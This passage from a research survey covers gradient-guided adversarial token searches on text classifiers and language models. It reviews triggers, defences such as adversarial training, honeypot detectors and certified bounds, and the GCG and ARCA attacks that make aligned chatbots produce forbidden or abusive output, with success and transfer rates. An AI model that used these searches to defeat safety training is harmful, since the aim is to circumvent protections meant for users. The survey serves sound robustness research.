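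Natural wording made the attack weaker, but the gradient still helped considerably, especially on negative reviews. When crowd workers compared the triggers alone, they judged the new ones more natural 77.78% of the time and those from the original search more natural 10.93% of the time. When they saw the triggers attached to reviews or SNLI sentences, they favoured the new ones 61.16% of the time. Workers who saw one text at a time called 44.27% of the new attack texts natural, which is more than the 22.84% for the original method but well below the 83.11% for unaltered text.

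The workers judged whether the text was natural, not whether its label was still correct, and a natural phrase can change the correct label. On SNLI, putting "he was jailed" before the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. A reader might ignore a meaningless word, but this phrase makes a claim that most premises don't support, so "entailment" may no longer be correct. The best random phrase lowered accuracy almost as much, to 0.09%.

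### When the trigger is an insult

Arockiaraj and colleagues, in work posted in May 2026, made triggers more grammatical by filtering the candidates from the original search. They kept only three-word sequences that matched common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam search kept the best five partial triggers, which it ranked by

score = classifier loss − 0.00005 · perplexity + 5

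where the loss is for the correct label and GPT-2 supplies the perplexity. The 5 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The penalty is mild: a rise in perplexity from 100 to 1,000 costs only 0.045, while the classifier loss ranges from 0 to 5. It mainly removes extreme gibberish.

| Search on SST | Trigger for positive reviews | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negative |
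|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | none | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Random words, chosen by loss | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Gradient | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Random words with both filters | next worthless misbegotten | 9.0% | 27.1% |
| Gradient with both filters | irredeemably disgusting garbage | 4% | 12.1% |

On positive reviews, the filtered gradient search found a stronger trigger than the unfiltered search did. Filters can only remove candidate triggers, so the unfiltered search must have missed better ones.

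All the triggers in the table express a negative opinion. If a text calls a film "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises it, a reader might take the opening as a mistake, a quotation or the reviewer's real verdict, so labelling the text negative is not obviously wrong. It could still be called an error because three words outweighed a whole review. But Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ask people to label the combined texts, so the 4% measures agreement with the original labels, and many of the disagreements may not be mistakes.

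The reviews that the trigger failed to flip also suggest that the classifier was treating the insult as an opinion. Several mention faults before reaching a favourable verdict, such as one that calls a film "frustrating and still oddly likable". The researchers suspect that the model gives more weight to what follows words like "but" and "still", which would be a sensible way to read a mixed review.

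They also retrained the classifier in 100 rounds, finding new triggers after each round and adding them to the training reviews. Training only on reviews with triggers worked best, raising accuracy on attacked negative reviews from 3.04% to 48.83% and accuracy on unaltered reviews from 82.47% to 83.88%. When the original reviews stayed in the training set, accuracy under attack reached only 32.94%. The abstract gives a starting point of 12%, but that matches the filtered trigger in the table, not the start of the retraining experiment. Because the reviews kept their old labels, the model was learning to disregard praise at the start of a negative review, which corrects an error only if readers would disregard it too.

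### Barring opinion words

The standard way to keep triggers from changing a review's sentiment is to bar a list of opinion words from the search. Wallace and colleagues did this to avoid what they call "degenerate triggers", such as "amazing" in front of a negative review. A reader has no reason to treat the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" as criticism, so the predictions it changed are much easier to call errors.

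Song and colleagues used the same list, and "combined energy efficiency" is perhaps the best evidence for the reply. It is readable and has nothing to do with film, yet it reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 20.0%. But they also reran the original search with the list, and it produced "vividly riveting soar" and "drown soggy timeout". "Riveting" is praise, and "soggy" isn't neutral. The triggers of Singla and colleagues had the same problem. A list therefore helps only if it is complete and the program applies it correctly, and someone still has to read the triggers.

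A list of opinion words cannot solve the problem for tasks such as fact checking, where almost any added word may change a claim's meaning. Of the 18 strongest triggers that Atanasova and colleagues found for their fact-checking model, 8 were negations. When they added an objective for preserving meaning, only one was a negation.

They then had GPT-2 write a new claim around a trigger word from a piece of evidence, and had people assess the results. The fact-checking model's F1 score was 0.866 on ordinary claims and 0.635 on claims built from the meaning-preserving triggers, and the assessors found most of the latter coherent. The text is more natural than an existing claim with a stray word in front, but the attacker loses the main convenience of a universal trigger and has to generate and check a new sentence each time.

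## 2018 to 2026: defences and what they cost

Researchers have mainly tried to protect text classifiers by training them on attacked texts, screening out suspicious texts, or proving that no edit of a certain kind can change a prediction.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training needs a fast attack, because it requires altered texts in bulk and each update to the parameters can make the old ones harmless. The strongest attacks are slow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which ranks token swaps with the gradient, as HotFlip does, and then runs the model on some of the best. Each step tests 128 swaps, so 64 steps take about 8,200 model runs per text. Attacking all 20,000 of the paper's training texts this way would take 164 million runs.

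Ebrahimi and colleagues had saved time by training on a weaker, one-shot version of HotFlip, but the full beam search still fooled their classifier on more than two-thirds of the test items. Howe's group kept the strong attack but used it on fewer texts. In each round they attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool and trained on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool. They also lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 as training went on, because the classifier soon learned to resist the short version.

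The study tested classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). The six tasks included spotting spam, classifying IMDB reviews and deciding which of two words is longer. The main attack used GCG to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each text. In two tasks, these tokens could not change the correct answer because the instructions told the model to ignore them. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample by hand for such changes.

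Increasing a classifier's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on almost every text and the largest on fewer than 20% of them. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The protection also held against 128 steps of GCG, twice the longest attack used in training, and against BEAST, a weaker attack that uses no gradients. These results look better than HotFlip's but are not directly comparable, because Howe and colleagues ran the training attack for longer, whereas Ebrahimi's group switched to a better search.

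The larger models kept most of their protection when GCG placed the added tokens 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. This test used only one set of trained models. Universal triggers usually go at the start, so training only on attacks at the end of the text would probably do little against them.

Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computation an attacker needs to fool a classifier on 2% of texts. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. This compares rates of growth, not total computation, because the attacker spends computation on each text while the defender spends it once. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending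 it, but none of the models tested had reached that point.

Adversarial training did not stop word-swap attacks on the Bangla sentiment classifiers in *destroR*. BAE still changed 54.2% of the correct predictions and TextFooler 32.1%. Training on all the attack families together worked best, but BAE's rate was still 51.7%, compared with 56.2% after training on paraphrases. The study has no matching figures for undefended models, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. BAE may also have changed the sentiment of some texts, as often happened in English, so some of the changed predictions may be correct.

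### Screening out suspicious texts

A perplexity filter rejects texts that a language model finds too improbable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Because it is an average, a short trigger can disappear in a long text. Suppose ordinary tokens average 4 and each of three gibberish tokens scores 12:

- In a ten-token sentence, the trigger raises perplexity from 55 to 346.
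- In a 200-token review, it raises perplexity only from 55 to 61.

Checking short stretches of text separately would expose the trigger in the long review, but would also raise more false alarms over rare names and typing errors.

An attacker can also choose more probable words, as Song and colleagues did with their natural triggers. BEAST builds its ending from tokens to which a small language model assigns high probability. On a random sample of texts, it got past a perplexity filter that Howe's group built.

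A honeypot is a decoy that security engineers set up to attract attackers. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, applied the idea to universal triggers. Their method, DARCY, deliberately gives the classifier weaknesses that a trigger search will find before it finds others:

1. Choose decoy words, called trapdoors, for each label. The program puts candidate words in front of texts from the other classes and keeps those that move the classifier's internal output furthest from those classes.
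2. Put the trapdoors in front of some training texts and give these the wrong label. If "queen gambit" is the trapdoor for "positive", the classifier learns to call a negative review positive when it starts with those words.
3. Train a second network to recognise the internal output that the trapdoors cause, and reject any text that produces it.

The trapdoors now work so well as triggers that a search tends to end on them. It may instead end on a similar word, so looking only for the exact trapdoor words would not be enough.

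DARCY scored 99% in most detection tests against attackers who did not know about its trapdoors, where guessing would score 50%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts on average, but most alarms can still be false when attacks are rare. If one text in 1,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggers and flags 1% of clean texts will raise about ten false alarms for each trigger it catches.

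Le's group then tested better-informed attackers. One ignored the 20 best words at each step of the search to avoid the trapdoors. For a BERT classifier on SST, one trapdoor per label caught only 1.6% of these attacks, while five per label caught 89.4%. Another attacker trained a copy of the detector and chose triggers that the copy missed. This reduced detection almost to zero with one trapdoor per label, but with ten or more, DARCY still caught over 98%. When an attacker had the real detector and included it in the search, detection fell sharply however many trapdoors there were.

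Most attacks in this field assume this last case, white-box access, so DARCY depends on keeping the detector secret. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes triggers that avoid the trapdoors by producing internal outputs close to those of ordinary texts.

A simpler defence caught more attacks than DARCY in one test but fewer in most. In this defence, developers run the trigger search on their own classifier several times and train a detector on the triggers they find. When attackers left the 20 best words out of their triggers, the detector caught 95.2% of attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews, compared with 85.3% for DARCY with five trapdoors. But for a recurrent classifier on SST, it caught only 35.9%, compared with DARCY's 89.4%. Le and colleagues suggest that SST has more artifacts, and therefore more possible triggers, than a few searches can find.

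### Proving that no listed swap works

A classifier's resistance to random edits is weak evidence that it will resist edits chosen by an attacker. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that for 90.66% of the texts tested, more than 90% of random combinations of word swaps left the prediction unchanged. Yet almost every text had nearby combinations that fooled the model, and a robustness guarantee has to rule out all of them.

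In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a fixed list of up to eight permitted replacements. These were near neighbours from embeddings that place antonyms far apart, filtered with a language model. An IMDB review typically had 10³¹ permitted variants, too many to test, so they used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the classifier's output for every variant.

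The toy classifier from the earlier sections, whose positive score is the first number of the sum minus the second, shows how. If the only permitted swap is "fine" for "good", the calculation is:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "good" (1.2, 0.2) or "fine" (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| "a" and "film" together | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The positive score is at least 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Any score above zero means "positive", so the prediction is certain to survive.

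The calculation can also fail when none of the allowed replacements changes the classification. Suppose the list also allows "fun", with an invented embedding of (1.7, 1.3). "A fun film" has a score of 0.4, so all three texts are still positive. But the ranges for the replaced word are now 0.9 to 1.7 and 0.2 to 1.3, and the lowest possible score becomes 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. That score combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "fun", but no word on the list has both. In a deep network, such errors can grow from layer to layer.

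Jia's group therefore trained the classifier to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · highest possible loss

where the second term comes from the interval calculation and κ sets its weight. Training starts with small ranges and gradually widens them to cover the full list. The classifier also learns to adjust its embeddings so that the ranges fit the permitted words more closely.

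On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 8% with ordinary training, 35% with altered texts added to the training data, and 75% with the interval method. On SNLI the figures were 41%, 71% and 75%, so the interval method had a much smaller advantage over adding altered texts. SNLI hypotheses are short and the attacker could change only the hypothesis, which probably left fewer combinations for the added texts to miss.

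The guarantee covers every combination of swaps on the list, but no other edits. In the toy example, it doesn't apply if a reviewer inserts "not", deletes "good" or misspells it. It also doesn't cover universal triggers, because they add words. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher published a certificate in 2025 that covers inserted and deleted characters, but only one or two at a time.

Interval calculations also have to follow every layer of the network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by running the classifier on many copies of a text, each with random word swaps, and combining the answers. If one class wins by a large enough margin, there is a statistical guarantee that no permitted swaps can change the combined answer. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with BERT, but each prediction takes many runs.

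### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, proposed a cheaper bound. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input number j, a limit on the size of the derivative anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit changes the input by δ, then

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|

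because a function cannot change by more than its steepest slope times the distance. In the toy classifier, both entries of M for the positive score are 1. Replacing "good" with "fine" moves the embedding by (−0.3, 0.2), so the score can change by at most 0.5, which is exactly how far it falls. For "fun" the limit is 1.6, although the score falls by only 0.6, since the formula ignores the fact that the two movements partly cancel. Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, which makes the classifier less sensitive to any change in its input.

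The table shows accuracy under three word-swap attacks for a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB. None of the attacks uses gradients.

| Training | PWWS | GeneticAttack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth bounds | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

The paper's introduction calls 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points above the interval method. Both numbers match the PSO column, so they measure accuracy under one attack, not proven robustness. With interval training, accuracy hardly varied between attacks, as one would expect if most of the remaining correct predictions were provably safe. The growth-bound results varied more, and a better attack might lower them further.

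Bouri and Saoud also applied the method to a classifier built on BERT. On 500 IMDB reviews, its accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, against 10.3% without a defence. However, they derive the matrix only for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of sequence model. The bound therefore doesn't limit how much a swap can change BERT's output, which feeds into the protected layers. In the same comparison, SAFER scored only 9.5%, despite its guarantee. One likely reason is that TextFooler can use words outside the list that a guarantee covers. Growth bounds did less for S4, whose accuracy under attack was 42.6% to 52.6%.

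### A detector for web attacks

Specialised classifiers have the same weaknesses. *WADBERT* (Luo and Zhao, 2026) describes a BERT-based detector for malicious requests to websites, such as attempts to slip commands into a database. The detector correctly classified 99.71% and 99.44% of unaltered requests on two datasets.

A request contains parameters, such as "id=9", whose order usually doesn't matter. The detector processes each one separately and averages the results without using their positions, so reordering them cannot change its answer. Reversing the parameters lowered the F1 scores of six rival detectors by between 2.5 and 11.4 points but did not lower this detector's score.

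Word swaps were another matter. The table shows the share of correct predictions that each attack changed. Only A2T-MLM uses gradients.

| Attack | CSIC2010 | SR-BH2020 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| BAE | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| CLARE | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| A2T-MLM | 35.1% | 36.3% |

A2T-MLM uses the gradient to decide which words to change and a language model to choose the replacements. BAE also chooses replacements with a language model, so the gap between the two is the best available indication of what the gradient adds. But A2T-MLM also changed more of each request than BAE did (10.8% against 8.3% on CSIC2010), which may explain part of the gap.

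Luo and Zhao warn that an altered request may no longer be valid or carry out its attack. If a swap breaks the database command, "harmless" is the correct label. Finding out how many altered requests still work would require running them against a test server.

### Accuracy, compute and coverage

The figures below for interval and growth bounds come from Bouri and Saoud, who compared both methods with ordinary training on two datasets and two types of network. The training times are for one pass through the IMDB training data with a bidirectional LSTM.

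| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered text | Compute | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with GCG | Usually the same or higher | Repeated attacks during training, nothing extra in use | Added tokens at or near the end, including from longer attacks |
| DARCY | About the same | 14 to 96 seconds to choose five trapdoors per label, plus a second network | Universal triggers, if the detector stays secret |
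| Interval bounds | 8 to 20 points lower | 293 seconds per pass | Every combination of listed word swaps |
| Growth bounds | From 1.7 points lower to 0.5 higher | 25 seconds per pass | Word swaps, as far as the attacks tested them |

Interval bounds give the strongest protection but reduce accuracy the most. On one ten-class dataset, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 74.7% to 54.3%. That loss might be acceptable if attacks were common and attackers had to use close synonyms, but spammers have no reason to limit themselves to a published list of synonyms.

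For most classifiers, adversarial training is the easier choice, if developers vary where and how they attack during training. Adding DARCY could protect against triggers at the start of a text, where Howe's training failed. But the two defences might interfere, because DARCY trains the classifier to respond to its trapdoors while adversarial training trains it to ignore added words. Howe and colleagues suggest measuring combinations of defences but did not test any.

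## 2020 to 2026: the same search on language models, and how much the gradient adds

The trigger search of Wallace and colleagues needs only a loss and its gradient at the input tokens, so it works on language models as well as classifiers. From 2020, researchers adapted it to write prompts, look for faults in models and attack chatbots. Comparing these versions helps show how much of the search's success comes from the gradient and how much comes from testing candidate swaps on the real model.

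### AutoPrompt: triggers that help

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, classified film reviews without changing a model's parameters, by using the ability of BERT and RoBERTa to fill in a hidden word. They put a few trigger tokens and a blank after each review, then read the label from the words the model proposed for the blank. Several words stand for each label, and the label's probability is the sum of theirs:

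p(label | text) = Σ p(blank = w | text), over the words w that stand for the label

If three words stand for "positive" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the positive label scores 0.17.

The search works as in the attack, testing 10 or 100 candidates at a time, but it raises the probability of the correct label, so the trigger makes the model more accurate.

On the two-class version of SST, RoBERTa scored 91.4% with the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. BERT scored 82.3% with a trigger and 63.2% with a handwritten prompt. Standard fine-tuning gave 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT. When the method was used to find prompts for recalling facts, the model's top answer was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt.

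Every review gets the same trigger, so the trigger carries no information about which reviews are positive. RoBERTa must already have had most of the ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. But Shin and colleagues used labelled reviews to choose both the trigger and the words that stand for each label, so 91.4% overstates what the model could do without examples.

### ARCA: searching for a prompt and its output together

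Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find faults in models that write text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, before their release. One example is a French prompt that the model continues in English. They searched for a prompt x and an output o at the same time:

maximise φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

Here φ measures how clearly the pair shows the fault, and λ sets the weight of the second term, which favours outputs that the model is likely to write after x. A search that changed only the prompt could influence the output only indirectly, which would make rare faults hard to find.

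The ARCA algorithm changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. For an output token, the gradient of log p captures only the effect on later tokens, so it is zero at the last position. The gradient leaves out how likely the model is to write the token itself. ARCA computes this part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. It adds the result to a first-order estimate of the effect on later tokens, then tests the best candidates with the full objective.

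ARCA's estimate averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas HotFlip's uses the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because first-order estimates become less accurate farther from the token where the gradient is taken.

In the earlier numerical example, HotFlip's score ranked the most damaging of the three candidates last. Averaging the gradients at all three ranks it first, but leaving out the gradient at that candidate puts it last again. A small random sample from a large vocabulary will rarely include the best token, so averaging can help only if the sample contains tokens at which the model behaves much as it does at the best token.

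When Jones and colleagues audited GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, ARCA consistently found more examples of the faults than AutoPrompt or GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax attack, did. Prompts that caused a fault in GPT-2 often caused a similar one in GPT-3.

### Robust models or weak attacks?

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to avoid harmful or abusive output, a process called alignment. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether existing text attacks could overcome this training. They let ARCA and GBDA choose up to 30 tokens and counted how often each attack made a model produce a chosen abusive word or phrase. The figures are for attack tokens placed after the user's question.

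| Model | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not trained as a chatbot | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA, trained to chat but not aligned | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna, aligned | 8% | 1% |

The low figures for Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases that they knew had a solution. They tried up to a million short token sequences in front of a passage and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They then chose a continuation with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether each attack could find an input that produced it.

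Brute force had already found a solution to every test case, so any failure was due to the attack. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that a failed attack was poor evidence that an aligned model was safe, and conjectured that a stronger text attack would succeed. They also expected this because some chatbots accept images as well as text, and changing the pixels made every such model they tested produce the abusive text every time.

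The test cases all came from GPT-2, so they measured the strength of the attacks rather than Vicuna's weakness. The study left out HotFlip and the universal trigger search, on the grounds that ARCA generalises and outperforms both.

### GCG: testing swaps at every position

Stronger evidence came a month later, in July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the attack that Howe's group later used for adversarial training. Carlini and Nasr were among the authors of this paper too. The attack looks for a short sequence of tokens that minimises

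L = −log p(target text | input)

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in where it tests replacements. AutoPrompt picks a position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements at every position, then tests a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists before choosing one.

In the paper's experiments, the attack listed 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, for a total of 5,120 possible swaps. At each step it tested 512 of them, or about 26 per position. AutoPrompt tested just as many, but all at one position, so it wasted the step if that position had no useful swap.

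All the attacks in the comparison ran for 500 steps. In the harder test, the model had to produce a given text exactly, while in the easier one any answer that attempted the forbidden request counted as a success.

| Model and test | GCG | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, exact text | 88% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama 2, exact text | 57% | 3% | 0% |
| Vicuna, any such answer | 99% | 95% | 4% |
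| Llama 2, any such answer | 56% | 45% | 0% |

The choice of positions mattered most in the harder test. On the easier test with Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG.

These results confirmed the conjecture for two aligned models and changed how researchers interpreted the earlier failures. ARCA's 8% on Vicuna is not directly comparable with GCG's figures, because the goals differed and Zou and colleagues did not include ARCA in their comparison. Some sequences also transferred to closed models, but very unevenly. At least one of several sequences worked in 86.6% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

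The table sets out how the three methods relate to HotFlip and the universal trigger search.

| Method | Purpose | What it kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt (2020) | Writing prompts | One trigger for all inputs, gradient shortlist, test on the model | Raises the probability of the correct label |
| ARCA (2023) | Auditing models | Gradient shortlist at one position, test on the model | Searches for the output too, uses exact probabilities where it can and averages gradients |
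| GCG (2023) | Attacking aligned models | Gradient at the current tokens, test on the model | Tests swaps at many positions before choosing one |

### Fourteen methods with equal compute

By 2026 researchers had tested many variants of GCG, but on different models and with different settings. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, June 2026) compared 14 search methods under the same conditions on four language models of 8 to 26 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each method searched for 20 tokens that would make a given text as probable as possible.

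Each method had 45 runs per model, covering 15 tasks with three random starting points each. A run could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as an original GCG run uses. For each task and starting point, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each had reached, then averaged each method's ranks. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | How it proposes swaps | Swaps tested per step | Average rank |
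|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, combined with those from earlier steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of the gradient | 32 | about 5 |
| GBDA | Optimised token probabilities | none until 100 final samples | near the bottom |
| HotFlip | Gradient | none | last |

A gap of less than 1.48 ranks could be due to chance, so GCG and RAL are statistically tied. PAL is better than both, and HotFlip is significantly worse than every other method.

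HotFlip chooses swaps by the gradient without testing them, so it can apply one that raises the loss and continue from there. RAL instead runs the model on 32 random swaps, without using the gradient, and takes the best. Their ranks suggest that testing candidates contributes more than choosing them by the gradient. This fits HotFlip's own experiment on AG News, where replacing the gradient with random numbers ruined an attack that had no tests on the model to correct bad choices.

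Random swaps are not as good as gradient-ranked ones, however. RAL tests one-sixteenth as many swaps per step as GCG and needs no backward pass, so it can take roughly 16 times as many steps for the same compute. PAL, the version of RAL that uses the gradient, ranked about two places higher. That gap is the best available measure of what the gradient adds, but PAL also tests four times as many swaps per step, which may also explain part of the gap.

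An attacker who can't compute gradients for a closed model but can see its token probabilities could use RAL and do about as well as with GCG.

The main results hold up under several checks:

- PAL came first and HotFlip last even with a thirtieth of the compute, although the order of the other methods changed more at that budget.
- Methods that reached a lower loss also succeeded more often when the researchers judged the models' actual replies (rank correlation 0.90).
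- The study's version of GCG reached about the same loss as a popular existing program, so faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain GCG's rank.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which turn a text into a vector so that a search engine can match it to queries. The task was to add 30 tokens to a passage so that it would match many queries on a topic. The attacks ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. PAL averaged 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14.

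Average ranks don't show how far apart the losses were, and the researchers mostly used settings from the original papers without tuning them for each model. They also didn't rank the methods on text classifiers, where the results might differ. In tests by Arockiaraj's group, the gradient's advantage over random search varied with the class under attack. However, Ben-Tov and Sharif found a universal trigger that misled a current text classifier on most unseen inputs.

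### How noisy the gradient's ranking is

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, directly measured how well the gradient ranks token swaps. They searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers that responds to a particular pattern, such as a word or topic. For 50 features, they drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones increased the activation.

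Swapping in a token near the top of the 1,024 ranks was not much more likely to help than swapping in one near the bottom, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. A search that tests many high-ranked tokens can find these rare large gains, while one that takes the top-ranked token without testing others will often miss them.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew replacement tokens from the language model's own predictions. Some of these improved the text even though the gradient ranked them near the bottom of the vocabulary, so testing more of the top-ranked tokens would not have found them. Most of the tokens ranked that low were punctuation or formatting.

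According to *GlitchMiner*, gradient estimates fail for distant tokens. AutoPrompt and GCG apply them to the entire vocabulary, so they have to test large batches to compensate. GlitchMiner considers only the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. It uses the gradient to choose eight of them, measures those eight exactly and continues from the best. ARCA addresses the same weakness by averaging gradients from across the vocabulary.

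The purpose of GlitchMiner is to find "glitch tokens", which a model often cannot even repeat when asked, typically because they were rare in its training data. It looks for tokens that make the model's prediction as uncertain as possible, as measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Across ten language models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitch tokens, about 10.5% more than the best earlier method found. This doesn't prove that better estimates caused the improvement. Earlier research had found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, so searching near a known one would probably help even if the estimates were no more accurate.

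### Visualising features and deterring copies

Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to by running a large collection of texts through the model and looking at which ones activate the feature most. This takes a lot of computation for a single feature, and it can't separate two patterns that always occur together in the collection. Cardoso and colleagues instead used the search to write texts for each feature.

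GCG often got stuck, and runs from the same starting text could end with very different results. ADAPT therefore starts with several beam searches, then alternates at random between using gradient-ranked swaps and using tokens that the language model predicts. It activated 70.4% of 486 features in Gemma 2, a small Google model, more strongly than GCG did. Three people also found its texts easier to interpret. When the researchers searched for a text that activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, the result included "Stark magnet", where Stark is a Marvel character's surname.

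The token swaps in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* are meant to deter companies from distilling a rival's model, which means training a smaller model on its written reasoning to copy its abilities. The swaps leave the final answer unchanged.

Swapping 30 tokens in each piece of reasoning had only a limited effect. The researchers suspect that 30 was too few, since another of their gradient methods changed more than 100 on average. The effect may also have been limited because the method, like HotFlip in the 2026 comparison, applies the highest-scoring swap without testing it. Testing would take far more computation here, because measuring a swap's true effect requires training a model on the altered text.

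Asking a language model to rewrite the reasoning in obscure, technical language worked much better. A small model trained on the original reasoning solved 74.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the same model trained on the rewritten version solved 13.6%. The rewriting used no gradients, although the researchers chose the instruction by testing different versions on other small models.
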